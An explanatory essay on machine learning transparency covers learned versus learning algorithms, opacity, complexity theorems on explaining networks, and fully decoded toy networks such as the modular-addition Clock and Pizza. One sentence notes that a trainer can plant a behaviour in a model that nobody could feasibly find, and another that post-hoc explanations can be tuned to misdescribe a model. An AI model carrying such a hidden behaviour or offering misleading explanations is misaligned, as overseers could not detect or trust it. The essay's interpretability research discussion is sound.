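# Can developers of machine learning systems be transparent about the algorithm itself?

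## What "the algorithm" means in a trained system, and the two claims about it

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for getting from an input to a result. For most of the history of computing, people wrote the algorithms that computers ran, and a company that wanted to show how its software reached a decision could show the code. In machine learning, a developer instead supplies many examples and a training procedure, which adjusts a set of numbers until the finished system, called the model, gives good answers. Such models help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or parole, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are made the same way.

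People affected by these decisions, and regulators acting for them, often ask developers to disclose the algorithm. Developers and their defenders have two standard replies. The first is that nobody, including the developer, can decipher a trained model, so there is no algorithm anyone could usefully disclose. The second is that where a system outperforms human reasoning, seeing how it works would not help its users. How good these replies are depends largely on what "the algorithm" means, and in a trained system it can mean four different things.

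### Four things under one name

Kathleen Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, counts at least two algorithms in any machine learning system: the learning algorithm, which guides the learning, and the learned algorithm, which the system ends up with. People also use "the algorithm" to mean the code and architecture, which specify how the model's parts connect, or the weights, the numbers set during training. A very small example shows how much these four can differ.

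A neural network is a mathematical function made of many small units called neurons. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) defines a neuron as a unit that multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through an activation function that acts as a threshold. Training sets both the weights and the biases, so "weights" will refer to both from here on.

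Suppose an office runs a three-neuron network on forms with two signature boxes. An empty box counts as 0 and a signed box as 1. Each neuron outputs 1 if its total is above zero, and 0 otherwise.

- Neuron A: 2.3 × (first box) + 2.1 × (second box) − 1.2
- Neuron B: −1.7 × (first box) − 1.9 × (second box) + 2.8
- Neuron C, whose output is the network's answer: 1.4 × A + 1.6 × B − 2.2

These nine weights are the whole model. Few readers could tell from the list what it is for, but they could find out by running every possible form through it.

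| First box | Second box | A's total | A | B's total | B | C's total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1.2 | 0 | 2.8 | 1 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3.2 | 1 | −0.8 | 0 | −0.8 | 0 |

The answer is 1 when exactly one box is signed, so the network catches half-signed forms. The columns for A and B also show the method. A outputs 1 when at least one box is signed, B outputs 1 unless both boxes are signed, and C outputs 1 only when A and B both output 1. The learned algorithm is "at least one, and not both." In a real system, nobody would have written that phrase down. Someone would have to work it out from the weights and from how the neurons respond, which is what "reverse engineering" means in the debate about trained models.

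The code for the network is a few lines that multiply, add and compare with zero. The architecture specifies that two inputs feed neurons A and B, which feed C. Neither depends on what the network does. Changing the −1.2 in neuron A to −2.2 stops the network from catching forms that have only the second signature. The code stays the same, so an auditor who had the code but not the weights would see nothing wrong.

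Weights like these normally come from training. The learning algorithm starts from random values, measures how far the model's outputs lie from the right answers on the training examples (the loss), and moves each weight a little in the direction that shrinks the loss. Then it does so again, a great many times. Take a model with a single weight of 0.5, whose output is that weight times the input. For an input of 2 and a right answer of 3, the output is 1 and the squared error is 4. The slope of the error at that point is −8, which means that raising the weight lowers the error. With a step size of 0.05 the weight goes up by 0.4, to 0.9. The output becomes 1.8 and the error falls to 1.44. This is gradient descent, the basis of the most common learning algorithms. (It needs neurons with a smoother response than the on-off ones above, because a hard threshold gives it no slope to follow.)

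A developer can publish that procedure in full, and textbooks already print it, but the procedure alone does not determine the final weights. Stein and Raidl argue that the result is sensitive to the random starting values and the training data, and that each adjustment feeds back into the next. As a result, they say, engineers with complete access to the training process may still not understand how the network learned. They call this learning opacity and distinguish it from prediction opacity, which is ignorance of what patterns the finished model has picked up. The debate about disclosure mostly concerns the finished model.

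A commercial network differs from the nine-weight network in size. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) puts the number of weights in today's most capable systems in the billions. A person who did one multiplication a second would need about 32 years to take one input through a billion weights. Doing the arithmetic might not help much, because, as Creel points out, someone with the weights and an image could in principle trace every neuron's response and predict the network's classification without knowing why it succeeds or how much each neuron contributed. Publishing weights gives researchers the material for reverse engineering, but they still have to do the reverse engineering themselves.

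### Where opacity comes from

In 2016, Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons why a person may be unable to see how a system reaches its outputs, and most later writers on the subject start from her distinction. As *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) restates it, a system can be opaque because a company or a state keeps it secret, because reading code is a specialist skill that most people lack, or because the mathematics of a large model involves a huge number of quantities at once and does not fit the scale and style of human reasoning.

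The office with the signature forms could produce any of the three. It could refuse to release the nine weights, release them to a clerk who has never seen a weighted sum, or replace the network with one of nine billion weights, which even the office's own engineers could not understand. Cynthia Rudin drew a similar distinction in 2019. As *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) summarises it, some models are black boxes to everybody because of their complexity, while others are black boxes only to people without proprietary access.

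COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant or prisoner is to reoffend, is a real case of secrecy. Judges in several US states may consider its scores in sentencing. Walmsley (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency*, notes that its owner treats the calculation as a trade secret. That secrecy doesn't show whether anybody could follow the calculation if it were disclosed.

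Burrell separated the sources of opacity because different forms need different remedies, a point that *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adopts. An order to disclose can end secrecy, but it doesn't help readers who lack training, who need a teacher or an expert to act for them. It also does little about a model whose form even experts can't interpret. So if the public lacks access to a model, a developer who responds to a demand for disclosure by saying that the model is too complex may be right but hasn't addressed the demand.

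### Kinds of transparency

Writers on transparency use that word about as loosely as others use "algorithm", and they use the same technical terms for different things. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Zachary Lipton (2016) complained that papers praised models as interpretable without saying what they meant, and he proposed separate terms. Creel and Walmsley later drew up their own schemes. Lipton uses "algorithmic transparency" for transparency about the learning algorithm, whereas Creel sometimes uses it for knowledge of whichever algorithm the system carries out. Creel more often calls this "functional transparency", a term Walmsley uses more broadly.

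| Term | Source | What a person would know |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic transparency | Lipton | How the learning algorithm behaves, for instance whether training is sure to reach a single best solution |
| Simulatability | Lipton | Every calculation behind a prediction, worked through in reasonable time |
| Decomposability | Lipton | What each input, weight and calculation stands for |
| Functional (or algorithmic) transparency | Creel | Which algorithm the system carries out |
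| Structural transparency | Creel | How the code brings that algorithm about |
| Run transparency | Creel | What happened on one occasion, on particular hardware and data |
| Functional transparency | Walmsley | How the system weighs factors in general, or how it reached one particular output |
| Outward transparency | Walmsley | What the system is for, how well it works, and whether one is dealing with a machine at all |

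The signature network is simulatable, since anyone can do the sums in a minute, and decomposable, since each neuron has a plain meaning. Large networks generally have neither property, but Lipton denies that this is because they are neural networks. Much depends on size, since a deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules may be harder to hold in mind than a compact network.

Creel thinks that being able to step through calculations is the wrong standard for transparency, because a person can follow one path through a program without understanding the whole. Creel's three kinds of transparency are also independent in practice, as examples from ordinary software show. Climate models accumulate so many local patches that scientists may lose track of which algorithm the models implement, even though people wrote every line. Cosmologists found coding errors in two standard software packages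 only when they compared the packages' results, which is a failure of structural transparency. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope and corrupt its data, and reading the code would not reveal the fault. A developer who cannot provide one kind of transparency may therefore still be able to provide the others.

Walmsley also argues that outward transparency takes little more than honesty, while functional transparency is in many cases difficult or impossible with current methods. Functional transparency can concern either a single result or how the program works in general. Someone whom COMPAS scores at 80 percent risk may ask why they got that score, given their answers to its 137 questions, or how the program weighs answers about family or housing in general. A satisfactory answer to the general question would usually settle the individual one, but the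 individual question can have an answer on its own, for example when a few extreme responses drove the score.

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a decision that a separate method produces afterward, and it requires no transparency of any kind. Lipton grants that such explanations can be useful, and observes that people explain their own decisions in much the same way. However, a developer can tune the method until it produces explanations that sound right but misdescribe the model.

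### Reading a model and copying it

In everyday engineering talk, "reverse engineering" a product can mean finding out how it works or building something that does the same job. For trained models these are different achievements. Here is a second network for the signature forms, with the same wiring and the same code as the one above:

- Neuron D: 1.8 × (first box) − 2.0 × (second box) − 0.7
- Neuron E: −2.2 × (first box) + 1.9 × (second box) − 0.8
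- Neuron F, the answer: 1.5 × D + 1.3 × E − 0.6

The second network gives the same answer as the first on all four possible forms, but it uses a different method. D outputs 1 when only the first box is signed, E outputs 1 when only the second box is signed, and F outputs 1 if either D or E does. An outsider who could submit forms and see the answers would need only four tries to reproduce either network's answers exactly. The outsider could not learn from further tries which method the network used, because the two methods differ only inside the network.

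With larger models, even copying becomes partial. Thirty yes-or-no inputs allow more than a billion combinations, so a copy built from queries matches the original on the combinations somebody has checked and may differ on the rest. LIME, a widely used explanation method that Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016, imitates a model only near one case. As Creel describes it, LIME queries the model from the outside and fits a much simpler model to its answers for similar inputs. Applied to a medical system, it can give a doctor a rationale for a diagnosis of flu. The system contained no such reason in readable form, only a weighing of hundreds or thousands of tiny factors, so LIME's rationale imitates the system's behaviour around that case and is not part of its learned algorithm.

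### The claim that nobody can decipher a trained model

Developers have said this about their own products for years. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, told Fortune (2021) that "we don't understand how these neural networks work", which makes their errors hard to reason about. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at a 2024 summit in Geneva, "We certainly have not solved interpretability", meaning the study of why models produce what they produce. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the fullest statement in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). He wrote that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work", and called this lack of understanding essentially without precedent in the history of technology. A footnote to the essay explains that developers set the architecture, the broad type of data and the training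 algorithm, but the model's actual mechanisms emerge from these.

Other laboratories agree. OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that it designs the rules of training and that the result is "a dense web of connections that no human can easily decipher". A month later, Google DeepMind (2025) described the internal decision-making of language models as "largely opaque". By September 2026, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), every frontier laboratory had a team working to find out what its own AI was doing. The same article quotes Altman, just before the release of a new OpenAI model, saying that "no one fully understands the consequences of this". His remark concerns what capable AI will do to the world, so it is poor evidence about how well anyone understands the weights, though it is often quoted alongside the other statements.

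*Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) states the strongest form of the claim, calling opacity a "structural and enduring property rather than a transient technical shortcoming". The argument is that a large model spreads its computation over so many interacting parts that any account simple enough for a person to understand must omit some of the interactions and, to that extent, misdescribe the model. If this is right, a developer who promised to disclose the learned algorithm could provide only a simplification of it.

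People on both sides tend to conflate the claims that nobody yet understands these models, that nobody could, and that the developer has not disclosed what it has.

The developers' own statements support the claim "not yet understood", and most support nothing stronger. Amodei reports that the conventional wisdom for decades held models to be inscrutable, and he rejects it. He would bet strongly that within five to ten years interpretability will be able to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI. OpenAI's sentence about the undecipherable web opens an announcement of progress in deciphering small models. "Not yet understood" describes the state of research, so a developer who relies on it has to keep checking that it is still true as the research advances.

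"Not understandable" needs a different kind of argument. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) distinguishes opacity in practice, which comes from the number of weights and connections, from opacity in principle. It holds that machine learning will often involve both, because the systems form their own models of the patterns in their data. That is rather thin support for opacity in principle. A training run could easily produce nine weights like those of the signature network without human guidance, and a table of four rows would still be enough to understand them. Philosophers have also made the impossibility claim about software that people wrote. Creel quotes Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg, who judged one form of transparency in complex climate models "impossible … by any method", and replies that partial transparency is often available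 and often sufficient for the purpose. Whether some networks have no short and accurate explanation is a mathematical question, and there are proofs that bear on it.

An algorithm is "not disclosed" when its developer chooses to withhold it. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) warns against taking claims of technical opacity at face value, because decision-makers choose the type of model and its opacity can help them avoid accountability. It adds that an organisation can usefully disclose facts about a model it cannot explain, such as the objective it set and the data it used. This seems persuasive, since a company that doesn't know what its weights mean can still publish them, along with the code, the architecture and the learning algorithm. It may have good reasons to refuse, such as commercial secrecy, but not understanding the learned algorithm isn't one of them.

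### The claim that seeing the algorithm would not help

The other reply would hold even if reverse engineering succeeded completely. Suppose researchers could print the learned algorithm of a system that diagnoses disease better than doctors do. The system does better because it uses patterns that doctors had not noticed and perhaps cannot weigh in their heads. A doctor who read the printout would be checking it by the standards of someone who diagnoses less accurately than the system. Walmsley, drawing on the philosopher Scott Robbins, writes that "if we already knew which considerations should be used, we wouldn't need ML". If developers insist on full functional transparency, Walmsley continues, there may be no advantage left in using machine learning.

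Lipton had already made two related arguments in 2016. He observed that some objections to black boxes seem to rule out any model that could match or surpass human ability on complex tasks, and that trying to win doctors' trust with transparent models might work against the longer-term goal of better health care. He also remarked that if trust is simply confidence that a model will perform well, then for a sufficiently accurate model "interpretability would serve no purpose". That conclusion depends on trust meaning nothing more than this. In Lipton's own example, police use a model's crime forecasts to decide where to send officers. Someone may trust the model to forecast accurately but not to account for racial bias in the arrest data, or for the way its forecasts send more officers back to places that were already over-policed.

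## Mathematical results on explaining a trained network

Developers have said that nobody can decipher a trained model. The closest theorems concern narrower problems, such as how long a computer needs to find a short explanation of one decision. Many of these problems are intractable in general, but this supports the developers' claim less than it seems to, because "in general" covers every possible network, including ones designed to be hard to explain.

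### Sufficient reasons

A sufficient reason for a decision is a set of inputs whose values fix the output whatever values the other inputs take. Suppose a lender's model has a single neuron and four yes-or-no inputs, with yes counting as 1 and no as 0. It approves a loan if this total is above zero:

3 × (steady job) + 1 × (savings) + 1 × (guarantor) − 4 × (missed payment) − 0.5

An applicant has a steady job and savings, no guarantor and no missed payments. The total is 3.5, so the model approves the loan. The job alone doesn't explain the approval, because someone with a steady job, a missed payment and nothing else would score −1.5 and be rejected. A steady job and no missed payments together explain it, because the model would approve the loan with or without savings or a guarantor. The four possible totals are 2.5, 3.5, 3.5 and 4.5.

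"Savings and no missed payments" passes the same check, with totals of 0.5, 1.5, 3.5 and 4.5. No single input is enough, and neither is any other pair, so this decision has two shortest explanations, both true.

Each open input doubles the number of cases, so *n* open inputs give 2 to the power *n*. A computer that checks a million cases a second would take 18 minutes to get through the billion or so cases for 30 inputs, and about 36,500 years for 60 inputs. These times are for checking one proposed reason, and finding the shortest reason by brute force means checking a great many.

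The lender's model can be checked with one sum, using the worst values for the open inputs (no savings, no guarantor), because each input pushes the total in only one direction. If that total is above zero, the total in every other case is too. Networks with several layers can't generally be checked this way, because a value that lowers one neuron's output may raise another's, and later neurons combine the two.

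### How hard the questions are

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, worked out how hard it is to answer four questions of this kind for different types of model. A decision tree checks one input at a time and follows a branch to an answer. A linear model, like the lender's, computes a single weighted sum.

| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
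|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most *k* inputs reverse the decision? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Is this set of inputs a sufficient reason? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most *k* inputs? | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With some inputs fixed, how many of the possible cases get a yes? | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

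"Polynomial time" means that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, which usually makes it feasible. For an NP-complete question, anyone can quickly confirm a "yes" given the evidence for it, but no method finds that evidence quickly in every case (assuming, as most computer scientists do, that the classes P and NP differ). For a coNP-complete question, anyone can quickly confirm a "no" given a counterexample, which here is a case where the proposed reason fails. Σ₂ᵖ is a level harder, because even checking a proposed short reason is coNP-complete. #P is the class for counting solutions, which computer scientists believe is harder still.

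Networks do badly on this table because they can encode any logical formula. Some neurons output their total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. With one input of weight −1 and a bias of 1, such a neuron turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1, which is "not". With *n* inputs of weight 1 and a bias of −(*n* − 1), it outputs 1 only when every input is 1, which is "and". Enough of these neurons can encode any logic puzzle, so a quick method for explaining every network would also quickly solve every such puzzle.

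The table supports the common belief that networks are harder to explain than decision trees or linear models, at least for most of these questions. But it also lists some questions as hard for decision trees and some as hard for linear models, though people recommend both for being readable. Anyone can follow a small decision tree from top to bottom, even though finding the shortest sufficient reason is NP-complete for trees as a class. A hardness result therefore doesn't prove that a model is undecipherable. Barceló and colleagues offer computational difficulty as a stand-in for interpretability, not as such a proof, and they acknowledge that the ranking changes with the choice of question and that their analysis considers only the worst case.

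### Finding circuits

Sufficient reasons concern a model's inputs, but researchers also reverse engineer its internals. They often look for a circuit, a set of connected neurons that together carry out one task. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied how hard it is to find a circuit. Their basic case is a sufficient circuit, a set of neurons that reproduces the model's output when all the others are switched off.

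Deciding whether a network contains a sufficient circuit of at most a given size is NP-complete if the circuit has to work for one input, and Σ₂ᵖ-complete if it has to work for all inputs. The problem remains hard even if the network is shallow or an approximate answer is acceptable, in any of the five senses of "approximate" considered.

Researchers usually test a circuit on a collection of inputs, but a circuit that matches the model on all of those inputs can still differ from it on others. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains the "interpretability illusions" that experimenters have reported, in which a circuit looked faithful until someone tested it on different data.

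Some more modest tasks are easy, such as finding a quasi-minimal circuit. This is a circuit that reproduces the output and contains at least one neuron known to be indispensable, though it may also contain neurons that do nothing useful. To find one, a researcher can put the neurons in any order and switch off the first half. If the output stays the same, the researcher switches off more, and if it changes, switches some back on. Halving the range each time leads to a neuron whose removal changes the output, and a network of a million neurons needs only about twenty tests. It is also easy to find neurons that respond to one set of inputs but not to another. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that a well-known automated method, which removes components one by one as long as the model's behaviour holds up, gets interesting results because it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. If so,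 researchers can expect to keep finding useful partial explanations quickly, but with no guarantee that they are the smallest or that they hold for every input.

### Several explanations of one network

Even with unlimited computing time, a researcher might not arrive at a single answer. The loan applicant had two shortest explanations, and the same thing happens inside networks. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a toy network with two yes-or-no inputs and six components, which outputs 1 when an odd number of the components output 1:

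- one component copies the second input;
- two components copy the first input;
- two components output 1 when the inputs differ;
- one component always outputs 0.

The pairs cancel out, so the network as a whole repeats its second input. The component that copies the second input is a sufficient circuit by itself. One copy of the first input together with one "inputs differ" component is also a sufficient circuit, though neither part is sufficient alone. Both circuits give the same output as the network on every possible input, but they describe different methods.

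Theorists call this a failure of identifiability, meaning that the evidence doesn't single out one explanation. It can also happen when someone starts with an algorithm and looks for it in a network, because several different parts of the network may match it perfectly.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that an intervention such as switching off a component can show that a behaviour depends on it without showing what the component does. Other components may partly make up for the loss, so the measured effect also depends on how the rest of the network responds. Hu and colleagues add that the features researchers extract from a network, meaning patterns of activity that stand for something a person can name, are one of several possible ways to divide up that activity.

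This gives doubtful support to a developer who says there is no single true account to disclose. The toy network has a complete account, in which one component carries the answer and the rest cancel out. Rival explanations appear only when somebody shortens that account by leaving part of it out. Nobody has a complete account of a large network, so rival explanations are a real problem there, and experimenters have begun to measure how often they occur. Hu and colleagues also note that the overall algorithm can stay fairly constant across training and model size while the components that carry it out change, which suggests that some of the disagreement is about detail.

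One response is to drop the requirement that an explanation be unique and ask only that it help people predict and change what the model does. That seems enough for some purposes. Both explanations of the loan decision mention the absence of missed payments, so an applicant given either one would know to keep paying on time. But a lender with two true explanations can choose the more flattering one.

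Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a person who trains certain kinds of model can also deliberately plant a behaviour that nobody could feasibly find, even with full access to the weights.

### The argument from the learning process

Stein and Raidl defend a different kind of limit. They claim that learning stays opaque even to engineers with complete access, and they base this claim on three properties that scientists find in complex natural systems.

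Sensitivity to initial conditions means that a small difference at the start can become a large one later. In a standard model from population biology, each generation's size is 4 × size × (1 − size), using the size of the previous generation. Starting from 0.51, the tenth generation is about 0.53, but starting from 0.52, it is about 0.996. In neural networks, the relevant initial condition is the rule for drawing the random starting weights. Stein and Raidl cite experiments in which changing only a parameter of that rule shifted the error on test data by as much as 12 percent or, in another case, determined whether training converged.

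The second property is feedback, meaning that adjusting one weight changes the slope that determines the next adjustment to all the others. Researchers therefore lack a workable formula for how training proceeds in realistic networks, and mostly have to run the training and observe what happens.

The third, context sensitivity, means that the outcome depends on the surroundings, which for a network are the training data and their order. Stein and Raidl describe an experiment in which an invisibly small change to one training image reversed the model's predictions on 16 of 30 test images.

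They conclude that removing these properties would require changing how machine learning works, and that some opacity may therefore be irreducible. They write that reducing it by any means other than building interpretable models from the start "might be a pipe dream".

This argument relies on an analogy with natural systems, and Stein and Raidl concede an important difference. A meteorologist never knows the exact state and laws of the atmosphere, whereas an engineer has a complete description of the training run and can repeat it, but cannot predict its outcome. For disclosure, it matters more that the finished model's weights have stopped changing, and that weights from an unpredictable training run can still be easy to explain, as the signature network's would be. If the pipe-dream remark also applies to finished models, the argument does not fully support it.

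### What worst-case results leave open

A hardness theorem rules out a quick method that works for every network, but the networks people actually train may not be among the hard ones. For example, there is no obvious reason why a model trained to predict loan defaults would encode a difficult logic puzzle. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a regular structure that makes them easier to explain, though they think the evidence so far is against it. They also write that their results "should not paralyze efforts" to interpret networks. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, is more hopeful. It concludes that networks contain structured mechanisms that researchers can reverse engineer in at least some cases, although its strongest examples are narrow tasks. The theorems don't settle which view is right, so researchers have to find out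 by trying to explain trained networks.

Hadad and colleagues tested proposed circuits in trained image-recognition models that researchers use to test verification software. They place a copy of the circuit beside the full network, feed both the same input, and have the software prove that the two outputs can't differ by more than a set tolerance anywhere in a region around a given image. This resembles the first question in the table above, which is NP-complete for networks in general, but the software could answer it for these models. The guarantee covers only small regions around chosen images. Still, circuits that earlier methods had found by sampling stopped matching the full network under even tiny changes to the input.

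In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used their understanding of a model to prove something about its performance across all possible inputs. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, to report the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, and the models got 99.92 percent of them right on average.

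The researchers studied the weights and found that the models give each number a share of attention that grows by a factor of about 3.4 with each step up in size, then copy whatever they attend to. All 151 models did this, though each started from different random weights. So at least on this task, sensitivity to the starting point did not keep training from reaching the same readable algorithm.

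Running a model on every input can prove its accuracy without any understanding of how it works, but understanding should make a shorter proof possible. Because these models only attend and copy, Gross and colleagues could show that if a model correctly handles certain simple inputs, with at most three different numbers, it must also handle the more varied inputs built from the same numbers. This greatly reduces the number of cases to check, and using more of the explanation reduces it further.

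| Method of proof | Accuracy it guarantees | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Check only the simple inputs | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Use the whole explanation | 70.2% | 2 million |

The guarantee weakens because the explanation leaves out small irregularities in the weights that look like noise. A valid proof has to allow for these combining in the most harmful way. When Gross and colleagues simplified several parts of the model at once, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short, human-readable reason why such errors don't accumulate. If they are right, part of a network can be impossible to decipher in a fairly precise sense, even when its main algorithm is plain.

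Later work has extended the method slowly. According to *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), Wu and colleagues showed in 2025 that a more detailed explanation gives a better guarantee for a proof of the same length. They showed this for networks trained on a family of mathematical operations that includes modular addition. People had to write a new proof by hand for each model and task, but the 2026 paper sets out a way to generate proofs from a crosscoder, a second network trained to rewrite the activity in many layers of a model as one shared set of features.

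The researchers tried this on a model with 33 million weights that writes children's stories. They got meaningful guarantees for single layers of a certain type but none for the whole model, and they say the procedure is not yet practical for large models. Much of the difficulty came from interactions between features. Their proof treats each neuron as if one feature drove it, but in an ordinary crosscoder the largest feature supplied on average only 30 percent of a neuron's total input from features. Training the crosscoder with a penalty on interactions raised that share to 60 percent, and it reproduced the model's activity almost as accurately.

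## Small networks whose algorithm has been recovered in full

Gross and colleagues' transformers, which find the largest of four numbers, already count against the claim that nobody can decipher a trained model. The best-known counterexample is a small transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out its method from the weights, then tested their account by switching off parts of the network and measuring what changed (ablation). One such case is enough to refute the claim that no trained model can be deciphered, but it doesn't show how many others can be.

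Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock because the count starts again after 12. Modulo 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112, and any sum of 113 or more has 113 subtracted from it, so 100 + 20 = 7. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and kept the rest for testing. The network has one attention layer, one layer of 512 neurons and, going by its dimensions, a little over 200,000 weights. By the end of training it got nearly all of the unseen pairs right.

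### Addition on a circle

The network receives each number as a bare label, with nothing to show that 5 comes after 4. For each label it looks up a list of 128 values, which training has set. Nanda and colleagues found that these lists consist almost entirely of sines and cosines, which amounts to placing the numbers around a circle. (For a point on a circle of radius 1, the cosine of its angle is its distance to the right of the centre, and the sine is its distance above.)

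The network uses several circles, each with its own frequency *k*. Going from one number to the next moves the point *k*/113 of the way around the circle. If *w* is the angle of that step, the number *a* sits at angle *wa*. The main network uses the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

The attention layer and the neurons then combine the two inputs, *a* and *b*, in line with two identities from school trigonometry:

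- cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)
- sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

The results give the position of the sum on the circle. The "modulo" part needs no extra step, because a full turn brings a point back to where it started.

Finally, the network scores every candidate answer *c* by cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which it gets from a third identity:

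- cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, which happens only when *c* is the right answer. The network adds the scores from all its frequencies and outputs the candidate with the highest total.

The same method works by hand for 3 + 4 modulo 5, where the answer should be 2. At frequency 1, each step is a fifth of a turn, or 72 degrees, so 3 is at 216 degrees and 4 is at 288 degrees. The cosine and sine are −0.809 and −0.588 for 3, and 0.309 and −0.951 for 4.

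- Cosine of the sum: (−0.809 × 0.309) − (−0.588 × −0.951) = −0.809
- Sine of the sum: (−0.588 × 0.309) + (−0.809 × −0.951) = 0.588

These are the coordinates of the point at 144 degrees, the position of 2. The table lists the scores for each candidate, along with those from a circle of frequency 2, where each step is 144 degrees.

| Candidate | Score at frequency 1 | Score at frequency 2 | Total |
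|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.809 | 0.309 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.809 | 0.309 | −0.5 |

The extra frequency widens the gap between the right answer and the next-best candidates. This matters much more modulo 113. A candidate that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14, almost as much as the right answer, but it scores −0.990 at frequency 35, so adding the two scores rules it out.

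### Tests of the account

If this account is right, the network should need only the five frequencies, and removing them should ruin its performance. Nanda and colleagues tested this by altering the network and measuring the loss, which was about 0.00000024 before any change.

| Change to the network | Effect on the loss |
|---|---|
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with trigonometric formulas | Up 3% |
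| Keep only the components at the five frequencies in the output scores | Down 70% |
| Keep only ten patterns of neuron activity, a sine and a cosine for each frequency | Down 50% |
| Remove those ten patterns and keep everything else | Up to 5.27, worse than guessing at random |

Removing any one of the five frequencies also clearly harmed the network's performance, but removing any other frequency did not. The network improved when the researchers deleted what they had identified as irrelevant, which is hard to explain if they were wrong about which parts matter. Their account doesn't cover every weight, however. The other 79 neurons fitted the formulas less well, and the five cosines explain 95 percent of the variation in the output scores.

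The account also revealed something about training that the network's answers didn't show. The network memorised its training pairs within about 1,400 passes through the data but did badly on unseen pairs until around pass 10,000, when it improved abruptly. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking". Nanda and colleagues tracked the "restricted loss", which is the loss when only the five frequencies are kept, and the "excluded loss", which is the loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed, throughout training.

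Between about passes 1,400 and 9,400, the ordinary scores hardly moved, so someone who tested only the network's answers would have seen little progress. But the excluded loss rose, so the network was coming to depend on the circles even for pairs it had memorised, and the restricted loss began to fall. The circular method was therefore mostly in place before the sudden improvement, which came as the network lost its memorised answers under a training setting that penalises large weights.

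Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, used the same method with three or four frequencies each. The frequencies differed from network to network.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* that some used a different algorithm. They named the method above the Clock and the new one the Pizza.

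A Pizza network also places the numbers on circles, but it averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The midpoint falls inside the circle, on a line through the centre that depends only on the answer. The network then identifies which line the midpoint is closest to, or which pair of opposite pizza slices it lies in. This is difficult when the two numbers are almost opposite each other, because the midpoint is then close to the centre, where all the slices meet.

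This weakness shows in the scores. A Pizza network's score is approximately the Clock score multiplied by the size of cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2), which shrinks as the two points move apart. Modulo 5, for example, 1 + 1, 3 + 4 and 0 + 2 all equal 2. At frequency 1, the Clock gives the right answer a score of 1 each time, while the Pizza gives it about 1, 0.81 and 0.31. In a network whose attention Zhong and colleagues had fixed in advance, the Pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variation in the scores from a single circle, compared with 75 percent for the Clock formula. That network was only 33 percent accurate with a single circle but 91 percent accurate with three, because each corrected some of the others' mistakes.

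Whether a network learned the Clock or the Pizza depended on its width and on how much its attention layer could respond to the input. Both settings appear in the training code, but nobody could have worked out either method from them. Zhong and colleagues could link the settings to the methods only after training many networks and examining the results. So publishing the task, the data and the training code does not disclose the learned algorithm, even for a task this simple.

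Zhong and colleagues' results also limit what the success with modular addition proves. Only 34 percent of their one-layer networks, and 6 to 12 percent of those with two to four layers, placed the numbers on clean circles. The rest also solved the task perfectly, but arranged the numbers in lines, three-dimensional curves and other patterns. Zhong and colleagues left explaining these networks for later.

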